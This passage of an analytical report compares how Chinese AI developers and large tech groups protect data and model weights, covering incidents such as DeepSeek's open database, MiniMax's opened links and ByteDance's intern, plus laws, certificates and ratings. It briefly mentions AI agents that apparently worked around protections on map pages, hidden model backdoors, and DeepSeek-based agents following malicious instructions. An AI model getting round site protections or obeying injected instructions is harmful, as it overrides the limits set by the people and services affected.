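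In the same week, DeepSeek blamed a "large-scale malicious attack" for trouble with its service and temporarily stopped accepting new users of its assistant, according to Nolan's *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users' chat histories* (2025). Huge numbers of genuine new users were also arriving, so it is hard to tell from outside how much of the trouble the attackers caused. Closing registration is a simple way to keep a service running for existing users when capacity is short. An AI team inside Alibaba or Tencent could have used the group's spare machines and the defences it already runs for other products. The attack, more than the open database, therefore suggests that DeepSeek lacked resources a large company would have had.

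### MiniMax and the secret links

HD Moore, chief research officer of the American cybersecurity firm Dragos, led a more systematic test in 2026. Dragos sent AI providers nearly two million requests containing private web links and dummy login details, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. Nobody else knew the links, so a visit to one meant a person or program had taken it from the request.

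When the requests passed through MiniMax's cloud, someone or something repeatedly opened the links two to three days later, even when the sender had opted out of data storage. 송's *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (2026) gives a wider range of 40 to 130 hours. One link appeared weeks later in a chat on Feishu, ByteDance's workplace app, and devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. Other companies also use Feishu, so the link's appearance there doesn't implicate ByteDance. The researchers also saw unusual traffic from the Moscow region but couldn't confirm that anyone there had opened a link.

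The visits stopped on 22 October. The researchers then saw attempts to download private code repositories mentioned in the prompts. This is potentially more serious than opening a link, because programmers who send code to MiniMax's models often include the addresses and passwords of the systems they are working on.

MiniMax said its security system had scanned for threats by automatically opening links in requests that came through other companies. It deleted the links, ended the practice and reported no evidence that whole conversations had leaked. It did not comment on the Feishu chat or the attempted downloads.

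The explanation fits some of the evidence. Companies do scan links for malicious pages, although a scan is most useful when the link arrives. A system that opens a link after 40 hours has to store it until then, which conflicts with a customer's instruction to keep nothing. A scanner also wouldn't normally post a link in a workplace chat. Someone with access to the stored links may have copied it there, perhaps while investigating a fault. An intruder or a careless contractor could also be responsible, and the published evidence doesn't show which explanation is correct.

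In response to the finding, MiniMax's American partner Atlas Cloud stopped sending it traffic and told users of the models M3, M2.7 and M3.1 Flash to treat any secrets they had submitted as compromised. OpenRouter, another partner, which passes customers' requests to many AI providers, removed three providers and tightened its privacy rules. It also withdrew the label that marked MiniMax as keeping no data and, as 송 reports, advised users to change their keys.

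If MiniMax's account is right, the fault lay in a security tool that the company had built or bought. Such a tool takes some resources, but nobody seems to have checked whether it conflicted with the company's promises to customers. MiniMax could have afforded a reviewer with the power to block a design, like the specialists who examine new products at Alibaba Cloud, and that reviewer might have caught the conflict. The discovery also reflects poorly on MiniMax because Dragos began its tests in July and the visits continued until late October.

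Apple removed MiniMax's companion app Talkie from its App Store on 25 November, citing sexual content, and nobody has established a technical connection between the removal and the exposed links, according to Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données* (2026). Coverage that combines the two can make MiniMax's security record look worse than it is.

### A résumé from Kimi and data sent to Claude

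In April 2026 Moonshot's chatbot Kimi gave a user another person's résumé during a routine task, revealing that person's real name, phone number and work history. OECD's *Kimi AI Model Leaks User Resume Data, Causing Privacy Breach in China* (2026) reports that legal action was under way and suggests that Kimi may have failed to keep users' data or sessions apart. Chatbots can also repeat personal details from their training data or from web pages, so the leak may have had another cause. If Kimi mixed up two sessions, Moonshot should have found the fault by testing with many simultaneous users. Such testing requires careful engineering more than a large security team, and one leaked résumé is not enough to show that Moonshot does it badly.

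OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025) reports that in May 2025 China's National Cybersecurity Information Center named 35 apps that collected personal data beyond what users had authorised or what their services needed. Kimi and Zhipu Qingyan, Zhipu's chatbot, were among them. The centre found the apps in one app store, Yingyongbao, over about a month. This was a privacy violation rather than a security failure, since nobody broke in, but collecting unneeded data leaves a developer with more to protect.

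A report Anthropic published on 10 September 2026 made a more serious allegation, that both Moonshot and DeepSeek had sent sensitive user data to its Claude models. Anthropic said the data included information from the military, the police and state-owned companies, according to 三村's *中国がDeepSeek・Kimiのを調査か* (2026). The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reports that China's internet regulator then began investigating the two companies, citing people with knowledge of the matter.

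Anthropic competes with both startups, so it has an interest in making them look untrustworthy. But it is also unusually well placed to know what happened, since the data would have arrived on its own systems. The regulator may still conclude from its investigation that the companies did nothing wrong.

If the allegation is true, staff or automated systems at the startups sent the data out themselves, with no intruder involved, perhaps to use Claude's answers to train their own models, a practice known as distillation. To prevent this, the companies would have needed someone who knew where user data was going and could order a product or research team to stop sending it, rather than more people to watch for hackers.

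### ByteDance's intern

ByteDance accuses a doctoral intern surnamed Tian of tampering with the code of an internal model-training project in June and July 2024. The company says he did so because he was dissatisfied with how it allocated resources, according to TechNode (2024). ByteDance dismissed Tian in August. The case became public in October, when posts on Chinese social media said a trainee had inserted code and changed parameters on a cluster of AI chips.

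Some of the posts put the damage at up to US$10m, and others claimed that the culprit had sat through meetings about the problem "pretending to be clueless" (Fortune, 2024). ByteDance, however, said the tampering had interfered with a research project in its commercialisation technology team but not with official projects or its other business.

In November ByteDance sued Tian for RMB8m (about US$1.1m), RMB20,000 in expenses and a public apology. The Haidian District People's Court in Beijing accepted the case. Legal disputes between Chinese companies and their employees are common, but a claim this large against an intern is unusual (Insurance Journal, 2024). The sum is about a ninth of the highest estimate on social media. The higher estimate could still be right, because a company may claim only what it can prove or what is enough to make its point. ByteDance also had a reason to play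 down the damage while it was competing to develop its Doubao chatbot.

If ByteDance's account is accurate, an intern had enough access to disrupt other people's training work, and the tampering continued into a second month. The company could easily have afforded tighter permissions or a second person to approve changes to shared code. Its large security department therefore protected this project less than the department's size would suggest, at least until managers identified a suspect.

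The case is also some evidence in ByteDance's favour, because the company acted about two months before the story spread and so didn't depend on outsiders to discover the problem. Tracing faults in a large training run to one person's changes is difficult, since crashes and disappointing results are common even without interference. At a startup that keeps poor records of who changed what, similar sabotage might have been mistaken for an ordinary bug.

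### The dispute over Baidu's data

In March 2025 internet users accused the 13-year-old daughter of Xie Guangjun, a vice-president in Baidu's cloud division, of publishing strangers' personal details after an online argument. The details included real names, state identity numbers, phone numbers and IP addresses, according to Sixth Tone's *Baidu Exec Tries to Diffuse Doxxing Controversy*. Many people suspected that the data came from Baidu. A circulating screenshot seemed to show the daughter admitting that a parent had supplied a database.

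On 17 March, Xie publicly apologised for his daughter's behaviour, and two days later Baidu denied that she had accessed its systems. According to TechNode (2025), the company's investigation traced the information to overseas "social engineering databases", illegal compilations of personal data. The South China Morning Post reported that Baidu's security chief, Chen Yang, repeated this at a briefing on 20 March, where the company also stressed its data anonymisation and access controls.

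Baidu described its protection of user data in two different ways. Reuters' *China's Baidu denies data breach after executive's daughter leaks personal info* reports that the company says it prohibits employees and executives at every level from accessing user data. According to Lingua Sinica's *Open Boxes*, Chen presented evidence at the briefing that "no employee at any level has access to user data". The claim at the briefing is much stronger, because someone could break a prohibition. It is also hard to take literally, because engineers have to maintain the databases. Baidu may have meant that nobody can read identifiable records without special approval.

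The public still had doubts after the briefing, even though Baidu also announced an alliance against doxxing (publishing people's private details). A company can't easily prove that data didn't come from its systems, particularly when a bank, a delivery service and a dozen websites may store the same phone number. Baidu investigated itself, although independent investigators could have compared the published details with its access records.

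The dispute is weak evidence of a security failure and somewhat better evidence of Baidu's security resources. Baidu had a security chief who could present technical evidence within three days of Xie's apology. A startup might have had to take its only senior security engineer off the investigation to speak to the press. But a well-organised response doesn't show that the controls worked before the dispute.

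### Shanghai's police data on Alibaba's cloud

In the summer of 2022, someone using the name ChinaDan advertised a database that supposedly held police records on a billion Chinese citizens. The records included names, addresses, identity numbers and criminal histories. The thief had first wiped the original database and left a ransom note demanding 10 bitcoin, according to Hmaidi and Arcesati's *Shanghai police-database breach exposes lax data protection*.

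The Chinese authorities neither confirmed nor denied the leak. Global Voices' *China* (2022) reports that journalists phoned people listed in a sample of the data, and everyone who answered their questions confirmed the details. This supports the authenticity of the sample, but it doesn't confirm the claim that the data covered a billion people.

The probable cause resembles DeepSeek's mistake. According to Dark Reading's *Big Questions Remain Around Massive Shanghai Police Data Breach*, someone had apparently left the database's management dashboard open to the internet without a password for more than a year. Insurance Journal's *Scrutiny of Alibaba in Record Cyber Breach May Ensnare All China Tech* (2022) reports that researchers who studied the data noticed signs of Alibaba's cloud service, including its domain name. Shanghai's authorities then called in executives from the cloud division,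 and Alibaba's shares opened 5.7% lower in Hong Kong after The Wall Street Journal reported the meetings, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2022).

Alibaba was accused of using an unsecured version of the database from 2017. *China Data*, published by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, disputes how much the company was to blame. It argues that the owner of data on a cloud is ultimately responsible for protecting it, and that Chinese authorities are eager to shift blame for their own failings onto companies.

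Cloud providers and their customers share responsibility for security, and without the contract it is unclear whether Alibaba or the police had to keep the database software up to date. Whoever opened the dashboard to the internet made a separate mistake. Alibaba might still have noticed during that year that a prominent customer's dashboard was exposed, because a provider can scan its own network for open databases and warn the owners.

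The leak is weak evidence of how Alibaba protects its own AI models, because it happened four years ago on a customer's system, and the group has since described extensive security reviews of its cloud products. It is more relevant to a startup that rents machines from Alibaba. The police used one of the country's largest technology companies as their provider, and their data was still open to anyone who found the dashboard.

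*We found a Chinese agent fleet* (Perez, Elasky and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary report by outsiders, describes a group of AI agents that worked around protections on another company's map pages. The agents probably came from the team behind Tencent's Hy models. The report raises questions about Tencent's control of its agents but describes no break-in at Tencent.

### Different kinds of failure

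The table sorts the main cases by what went wrong and who is known to have noticed. The mistakes differ too much for a total to be very useful.

| Case | Kind of failure | Who noticed | What was exposed or affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's database (2025) | Basic configuration | Outside researchers | Chats, keys and internal records |
| Attack on DeepSeek's service (2025) | Availability | The company | New registrations |
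| Kimi's résumé leak (2026) | Probably a fault in separating users | A user | One person's résumé |
| MiniMax's links (2026) | Handling of customer data, partly unexplained | Outside researchers | Links in prompts, possibly other secrets |
| DeepSeek and Moonshot data sent to Claude (2026) | Alleged misuse of data by the companies | Anthropic | Sensitive user data |
| ByteDance's intern (2024) | Insider control | The company, before the public | A research project in model training |
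| Baidu's doxxing dispute (2025) | No failure established | Internet users | Identity and phone numbers |
| Shanghai police data (2022) | Basic configuration, with a dispute between customer and provider | A thief | Police records |

Basic configuration errors are the failures most directly related to the resource gap, because a company with enough security staff and automatic scanning should rarely leave a database open. DeepSeek's exposed database is a clear example at a startup. The Shanghai leak involved the same mistake on the cloud of a large company, Alibaba. It lasted much longer than the three weeks covered by DeepSeek's logs and exposed far more sensitive records. But Alibaba may not be solely responsible, because its customer may have chosen the configuration.

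Insider control depends less on staff numbers. A large company has more interns, contractors and former employees to track, but it can pay for detailed records and regular access reviews. A startup's managers may know every researcher by name, which helps them spot a disgruntled one, but they may also give everyone access to everything. ByteDance's case shows that a large company can get this wrong, but not whether DeepSeek or Zhipu would have done better.

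Cloud providers record security failures caused by customer error far more often than startups do, because they have thousands of customers who can misconfigure a system. Counting all these cases against the provider would make Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance look less secure simply because they run clouds. Excluding them all would be too generous, so the fairest approach is to judge the provider in each case on what it controlled, such as whether it chose safe default settings and warned customers about dangerous ones.

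### Why a count of incidents misleads

Four cases remain after excluding the attack on DeepSeek's service, the unproven allegations and the customer's system in Shanghai. Three occurred at startups (DeepSeek's database, MiniMax's links and Kimi's résumé leak) and one at a large company (ByteDance's intern). This seems to support the resource gap, especially since the large companies have many more systems and users.

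Chance alone could easily produce such a split. If each of four cases were equally likely to occur in either group, the split would be three to one or more uneven, in either direction, 62.5% of the time, and four to zero 12.5% of the time. This calculation doesn't account for the difference in exposure, but it shows that four cases can establish little.

Fame also affects how many failures are recorded. Wiz examined DeepSeek because the startup was in the news, and a security firm gets more attention for finding a flaw at a famous company. The large companies are famous too, but they have far too many systems for an outsider to check quickly. If researchers examined all of DeepSeek's public addresses but only a twentieth of Alibaba's, they would on average find one open database at each company, even if DeepSeek had one and Alibaba had 20.

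Bug-reporting programmes may keep some of the large companies' failures out of the public record. A researcher who finds an open database at Tencent can report it to the company's security response centre for a reward, and the public may never hear about it. DeepSeek had no easily found programme like this, and Wiz published its discovery of DeepSeek's open database after the company had closed it. Some of the difference in the public record may therefore reflect how companies receive reports of security failures rather than how often they make mistakes.

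Better monitoring could raise or lower the number of incidents that become public. Companies that monitor their systems well find more incidents. ByteDance could take its intern to court because it had traced the tampering to a person. A startup with weaker records might have restarted its training run without learning that anyone had interfered. But a large company with better monitoring might also stop an intrusion before it becomes serious enough to report.

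The most damaging kind of theft for an AI developer is among the least likely to appear in a list of incidents. The Shanghai leak became public because the thief wanted a buyer, but a competitor or foreign intelligence service that copied an unreleased model would want the owner not to find out.

Incident databases have their own biases. The OECD's AI incident monitor draws on press reports, so it favours events that attract journalists, and it uses AI to write its summaries. Counting its entries also ignores differences in scale, since the entry for Kimi concerns one person's résumé and the entry for the May 2025 notice covers 35 apps.

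Dragos sent similar bait to several providers, which is a better method than waiting for failures to surface because the result depends less on which companies are famous. If Qwen, Doubao and DeepSeek received the same number of links and nobody opened them, MiniMax's result would reflect a real difference between developers. The News International's account does not list the other providers, so that comparison is not yet possible. A similar test of all eight companies would be quite cheap, as would a monthly scan of their public addresses for open databases. Researchers could then divide the number of faults by the number of addresses to correct for the larger companies' size.

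### What a leaked database shows about model weights

Wiz found chats, keys and internal records in DeepSeek's ClickHouse database but did not report finding model weights. This is expected, because developers use ClickHouse to search large numbers of short records and usually keep weights as very large files in separate storage. The two systems may have different passwords, networks and administrators.

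To steal the weights, an intruder would still have needed to use control of the database to take over its server, or to find a useful password in the logs. They would then have had to reach the internal network where DeepSeek trains its models, find the right files, get permission to read them, and copy perhaps a terabyte of data without setting off an alarm. The logs could have helped with some of this because they revealed keys and the folder layout. But a single well-placed barrier, such as a training network with no connection to the public servers, could have stopped the intruder.

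The database is still relevant to how well DeepSeek protected its weights, because careless habits tend to spread within a company. Suppose half of all AI startups protect their weights badly, and 40% of those leave a database open at some point, compared with 20% of the others. A startup that left a database open would then have a 67% chance of protecting its weights badly, compared with 50% for startups overall. The true figures are unknown, and the difference would be smaller if different teams managed the database and the weights.

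The damage from a theft would also have depended on which model the intruder took. DeepSeek had already released R1's weights, so the most valuable targets would have been an unreleased successor and the company's private training code and data.

ByteDance's incident involved access closer to the model weights than DeepSeek's did, though it isn't known to have leaked any data. Someone who can change a training run's code can alter the resulting model and, depending on the company's permissions, may be able to read its checkpoints. A hidden change could make a model fail in particular situations but perform normally in tests. ByteDance says the tampering was confined to one research project, but it hasn't published the technical evidence that would let outsiders check.

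## Certificates, legal requirements and outside ratings

Laws, certificates and ratings do little to distinguish large companies from startups, although they involve outsiders and so might allow a fairer comparison than the companies' own reports. The main legal duties apply to both groups, a certificate may cover only part of a company, and the best-known ratings measure how models behave or how much a company publishes.

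### Legal duties for every developer

China's Cybersecurity Law covers "network operators", meaning anyone who owns or runs a network or provides services through one. All eight developers fit this description, and the startups are not exempt. They must write internal security rules, name someone responsible for security, take technical measures against intruders, keep network logs for at least six months, and back up and encrypt important data. They must also keep the user information they collect strictly confidential, according to Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*.

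The first changes to China's Cybersecurity Law since 2017 took effect on 1 January 2026. They add an article on AI, raise fines for neglecting cybersecurity and apply the law more broadly outside China, according to the Library of Congress's *China: Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* (2026). Mondaq's *Revisions to Cybersecurity Law Completed* reports that the maximum fine is now RMB10m. That is equal to about 1.4% of Zhipu's 2025 revenue and 0.001% of Tencent's.

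Other penalties would hurt a large company more. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a rating of AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, includes a guide to Chinese regulation. The guide lists possible penalties that include fines of up to 5% of turnover, suspension of a service and removal from app stores. For Tencent, 5% of turnover would be about RMB37.6bn. Suspension would be most dangerous for a startup that earns nearly all its money from one platform.

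The Cybersecurity Law also makes the Multi-Level Protection Scheme mandatory. A company grades each system from one to five, according to how much harm would follow if it failed or an intruder took it over. The company registers systems graded two or higher with the police. A grade-three system needs an assessment every year, and the requirements cover physical access, network boundaries, logins, logs and staff management.

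The grade depends on the system, not on the size of its owner. A minor Tencent website can have a low grade, while a startup's main platform may need a high one. Zhipu's duties have therefore probably grown with its online business, even though its staff has shrunk.

The scheme may do little to protect unreleased models because its grades reflect harm to the public and the state much more than the owner's commercial losses. A research cluster with no outside users could receive a low grade even though it holds the company's most valuable files. AI teams at both Alibaba and Moonshot would have this problem, and only their own managers could correct it, by protecting the cluster better than the law requires.

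The Data Security Law took effect on 1 September 2021, according to Haynes Boone's *Strictest Amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law In Effect* (2026). Companies that handle data must have a system for managing its security, train their staff, monitor risks, and notify users and the authorities of security incidents. Companies that handle "important data" must also put a named person and department in charge of its security and send regulators regular risk assessments. The law defines data so broadly that model weights and training code probably count, but it is less clear whether regulators would treat them as important data.

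Some legal duties may make model weights harder to protect. In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Remler (2026) writes that Chinese rules from 2022 and 2023 give the authorities access to training data and model parameters. Each additional person with access could leak a model or lose control of a password. Large companies and startups are equally exposed to this risk, since neither can easily refuse.

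Legal duties also don't guarantee compliance. The Cybersecurity Law already applied to DeepSeek when it left its database open in January 2025. Police forces supervise the Multi-Level Protection Scheme, but the Shanghai police's own records leaked in 2022.

### A national standard mostly about content

China's national standard for generative AI services, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. Despite its title, most of it concerns what models produce. It lists 31 risks, from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to giving answers that contradict common scientific knowledge, but doesn't include the theft of the provider's own model.

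A few requirements do concern intruders. Providers must regularly audit their code and development frameworks and fix the flaws they find. They must check models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and monitor what users type for attempts to steal data or insert malicious instructions. They must also back up their data and models.

The requirement most relevant to model weights is that providers separate the environment where they train models from the one where the models answer users. This could stop an intruder who takes over a public server from reaching the training cluster. But the servers that answer users hold a copy of the released model, so the separation mainly protects unreleased models and training data. Providers may separate the two environments with software on shared hardware, which is cheaper than using different machines but leaves more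 room for mistakes. The requirements don't limit how many employees can copy the weights.

Many of the content rules have fixed minimums:

- a library of at least 10,000 keywords, with weekly updates
- at least 2,000 test questions, with monthly updates, to check whether a model's answers are acceptable
- at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer
- a manual check of at least 4,000 items for each type of training data, such as text or video

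These minimums are the same for Tencent and MiniMax. If each item took one minute to check, a company that trained on text, images, audio and video would need about 267 hours for the manual checks alone, or nearly seven weeks of one person's time. That is a small burden for a company of any size, but at a startup it may fall on the same few people who handle data security. Zhipu's database of 500,000 sensitive terms is 50 times the keyword minimum, so the company clearly puts substantial effort into content control.

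The standard also requires providers to have enough monitoring staff for the scale of their service, but these staff monitor the quality and safety of answers, handle complaints and follow changes in policy.

| Duty | Main purpose | What makes it heavier |
|---|---|---|
| Security rules, a responsible person and network logs (Cybersecurity Law) | Keeping intruders out | More systems to cover |
| Grading and assessing systems (Multi-Level Protection Scheme) | Keeping intruders out | Greater harm if a system fails |
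| Risk monitoring and notification (Data Security Law) | Protecting data | Holding important data |
| Code audits and separate training environments (generative AI standard) | Keeping intruders out | More code and models |
| Keyword libraries and test questions (generative AI standard) | Controlling content | More languages and types of output |
| Monitoring personnel (generative AI standard) | Controlling content | A larger service |

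The standard is formally a recommendation, but the Future of Life Institute explains that regulators use it to judge whether companies comply with binding rules, so a public service can hardly ignore it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translated the State Administration for Market Regulation text, questions in its introduction whether regulators can enforce the stricter measures when competition is so fierce and companies release new models so quickly.

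Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft the standard, so the large companies and the startups each supplied two of the eight developers. This is a small sign that DeepSeek and MiniMax have people who understand the rules, though given the standard's subject, they could be lawyers or content specialists rather than security staff.

### What an ISO certificate covers

To obtain an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, a company first chooses which offices, systems and activities the certificate will cover. It assesses the risks to them and explains which of the standard's security controls it will use. An outside auditor reads these documents, interviews staff and checks samples of evidence, for example to see whether the company closed the accounts of ten people who had left. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year in between.

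An auditor who follows this procedure can establish that a company manages security in an organised way. But the auditor doesn't try to break into the company's systems, and a company with a tiny security team can pass if the team does what the documents describe. A certificate is therefore better evidence of how a company manages security than of the resources it devotes to it.

Zhipu's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report*, dated 27 March 2026, lists ISO/IEC 27001:2013. A new edition of the standard came out in October 2022, and certificates for the 2013 edition ceased to be valid after 31 October 2025. Zhipu may have switched to the 2022 edition and kept the old name in its report, or it may have listed a certificate that was valid for most of 2025 and then lapsed.

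The 2022 edition added controls for cloud services, system configuration, preventing data leaks and monitoring for unusual activity. These controls are important for Zhipu because it rents computing power and its online business is growing.

Zhipu lists four other certificates. ISO/IEC 27701:2019 covers managing personal data, and ISO/IEC 42001:2023 covers how a company develops, runs and monitors AI systems. The other two are a Level 2 certificate in a Chinese data management scheme, the second lowest of five levels, and a one-star certificate for assessing how its work affects privacy. These four may improve security indirectly, but only ISO/IEC 27001 deals mainly with information security as a whole.

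Tencent Cloud and Alibaba Cloud advertise much longer lists of certificates. Both have ISO/IEC 27001 certificates and related ones for cloud services and for personal data in public clouds, and meet the payment-card industry's security standard. They need so many partly because a bank, a retailer and a foreign government agency may each require a different one before buying. The length of the list reflects the variety of customers as well as the quality of the protection.

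What a certificate covers matters more than how many a company has. Suppose Alibaba Cloud had 20 certificates for its data centres and Zhipu had one for the cluster where it trains GLM. Zhipu's certificate would be better evidence of how well an unreleased GLM model is protected than Alibaba's 20 would be for Qwen, unless Alibaba's also covered the Qwen researchers' accounts and files. Zhipu lists its actual certificate without stating the scope. If it covers only the customer platform, it is also weak evidence about unreleased models.

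Customers can ask a company for its certificate, which states the scope, and anyone can look up a company in the public register run by China's certification authority. The register would also be the best place to check DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, for which the comparison has no certificates. Companies get certificates to show them to customers, so finding none in the register would be fairly good evidence that a startup didn't have one, but much weaker evidence that its security was poor. MiniMax, for example, may have little reason to get certified, because it earns much of its money from consumer apps, whose users rarely ask for an audit.

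### Two voluntary pledges

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI safety. They included DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba, Baidu and a ByteDance subsidiary, according to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and politics. At least three of the four large companies and two of the four startups signed, so the pledge does little to distinguish the large companies from the startups.

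The signatories supported a testing system for AI development that includes red-teaming. In network security, a red team tries to break into a company's systems, but similar testing in China's generative AI standard means asking a model thousands of questions to see whether its answers are acceptable. A company could do this thoroughly without finding out whether an intruder could steal the model.

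Researchers disagree about what the pledge means. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace saw strong similarities with Western thinking about catastrophic risks. Alex Colville of the China Media Project replies that the pledge should be read in light of standards that ten of the 17 signatories helped draft, which put political security first. This dispute is about the purpose of testing models, so even if Singer is right, the pledge would be little evidence of how many people guard the companies' systems.

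The Frontier AI Safety Commitments that Zhipu signed in Seoul are more useful here because they include a promise to protect unreleased weights, though outsiders can't easily check whether Zhipu keeps it. Zhipu also promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris AI summit in February 2025, which outsiders can check. The Future of Life Institute found that Zhipu still had no published framework in the summer of 2026.

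Because Zhipu missed that deadline, its signature is weaker evidence of spending on security. The company may still have kept its promise about model weights, since it could tighten access to a cluster without publishing a policy. Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published safety frameworks either. One of the institute's reviewers dismissed the commitments of companies without frameworks as "generic and used only as a reference".

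### An index that can't see security spending

The Future of Life Institute's index covers nine companies, including Zhipu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence until 3 June on 37 indicators in six categories. Most of it came from public documents, benchmark results and press reports. The institute also sent the companies a survey, which Zhipu answered and Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in the categories they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades.

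| Category | Zhipu | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F |
| Existential safety | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- |
| Overall grade | D- | D- | F |
| Overall score (maximum 4.3) | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.47 |

Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud are effectively tied. If a category had five reviewers and one of them raised Alibaba Cloud's grade from D to D+, its overall score would rise by 0.01 and match Zhipu's. One startup scored about the same as Alibaba Cloud and another scored well below it, so the scores don't support the idea that belonging to a large company leads to a better result. Three companies are also too few to establish a pattern, and the index leaves out Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu, Moonshot and MiniMax.

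The index measures a mixture of model behaviour, disclosure and governance, not how well a company keeps intruders out. The institute acknowledges that it can't assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights because they rarely disclose it. Instead, it looks at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks that their models create. Even its bug bounty indicator covers rewards for finding safety problems in a model's behaviour.

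Two of the reviewers' positive findings relate more closely to security resources. They credited Alibaba Cloud with a two-layered safety strategy involving both the Qwen team and Alibaba's security team. This is one of the few outside indications that the group's central specialists work with the people who build Qwen, although they may only be checking the model's answers. The reviewers also noted that Zhipu had some meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents and reducing threats when it uses its own models internally. Zhipu had answered the survey, so it could describe work that Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek may also do.

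The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and several of its reviewers share its concerns, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out. The French developer Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights.

Mistral's complaint could also apply to Chinese developers. One indicator is whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard once anyone can download the weights. DeepSeek could lose marks for this even if its internal network were very secure. But releasing weights doesn't prevent a company from answering a survey or publishing a safety framework, so it explains only part of a low score.

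### Ratings of models and of disclosure

Remler assessed systems from seven of the eight developers, all but ByteDance, which is broader coverage than the Future of Life Institute's. The assessment includes security vulnerabilities, but these are weaknesses in the models that could harm users or the United States, not weaknesses in the companies' own networks. Remler mainly asks how much Chinese AI threatens American national security, so a model that is good at breaking into computers counts as a greater threat however well its developer protects it.

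AI agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions. If a developer's own staff use such agents, they may give an intruder another way to reach internal files. The comparison was with American models, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek's are worse than Alibaba's or Tencent's.

The research firm SemiAnalysis checked 857 models for safety disclosures. The models came from all eight developers and another startup, StepFun, and were released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 31, or 3.6%, had a published safety result for that specific model, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Nine models had results available by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

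These figures measure what companies publish about their models' behaviour. The companies may have tested many more models in private, and a public service in China normally has to pass a safety assessment before launch. The totals also mix large companies with startups. Even a breakdown by company could mislead, because a developer that releases dozens of small variants of one model could have a low percentage despite testing its main model thoroughly.

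Alibaba also cites a cloud security ranking by the market research firm IDC. This ranking is more relevant to a company's own security than the other ratings, since a provider needs skilled people to build and run the protections it sells. But it covers only what cloud providers sell to customers, so it can't include the four startups, and a high position for Alibaba Cloud doesn't show whether Qwen's researchers use those products.

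### The objection to Western criteria

People in China's AI industry say their companies reduce risks in their own way and that outsiders shouldn't judge them through a Western lens, according to The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism*. Lim (2026) argues in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that Beijing wants an equal say when countries set AI standards.

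The objection partly applies to the Future of Life Institute's index. Western companies often make voluntary promises and publish long documents about them, while Chinese companies deal more with regulators. A filing that only a regulator has read will earn few marks for openness. The institute accepts that this difference may partly explain why Chinese companies make fewer voluntary commitments. It gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese rules for each category, and one of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, is a professor in Beijing. These steps reduce the problem, but the institute still chooses the categories.

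The objection is much weaker for protecting systems from intruders. A database without a password is equally easy to read in Hangzhou and California, and China's own laws require companies to prevent intrusions. Zhipu chose to obtain international certificates, and Tencent and Alibaba use them to win customers. Any of the eight developers could also provide better evidence using China's own standards, for example by publishing the protection grade of the cluster where it trains its models and the date of the last outside assessment.

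## Whether Western AI developers show the same gap

The idea that large companies protect AI better than startups comes from the West, where Google, Microsoft and Meta develop AI inside much bigger businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic develop it independently, as xAI did until SpaceX absorbed it in February 2026. This gap in the West is only partly documented. Google and Microsoft clearly have huge security organisations, but they have also had serious failures, and Anthropic provides one of the clearest recent examples of a developer giving up time to protect model weights. No known public source states how many people guard AI models at any of the six companies.

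### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google is a strong example of a large company with an advantage in security. It employs Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, and it bought the incident-response firm Mandiant in 2022. In March 2025 it agreed to pay US$32bn for Wiz, the firm that had found DeepSeek's open database. But Google's specialists didn't stop an insider who used a very simple method. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and computing clusters. Prosecutors said Ding pasted the material into a notes app on a work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account over about a year.

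Microsoft has published the closest figure to a security headcount. In April 2025 it said its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme, had used the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. That is about 22 times the combined staff of Zhipu and MiniMax in mid-2026. The figure covers work on all of Microsoft's products, so it isn't the size of a security department, and it doesn't show how many people protect AI models. Microsoft started the programme after Chinese hackers read customers' email in 2023, an intrusion that the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board later called preventable.

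Meta has paid outside researchers to report security flaws since 2011, yet the weights of its first LLaMA model leaked in 2023. Meta had given them only to approved researchers, and someone posted them online within about a week. The leak probably came from a person with legitimate access, so a larger network-monitoring team might not have prevented it. In September 2025 Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at Meta's messaging service WhatsApp, alleged in a lawsuit that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data. Meta rejects the allegations. If they are true, WhatsApp had weak internal controls despite its parent company's wealth.

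### OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic

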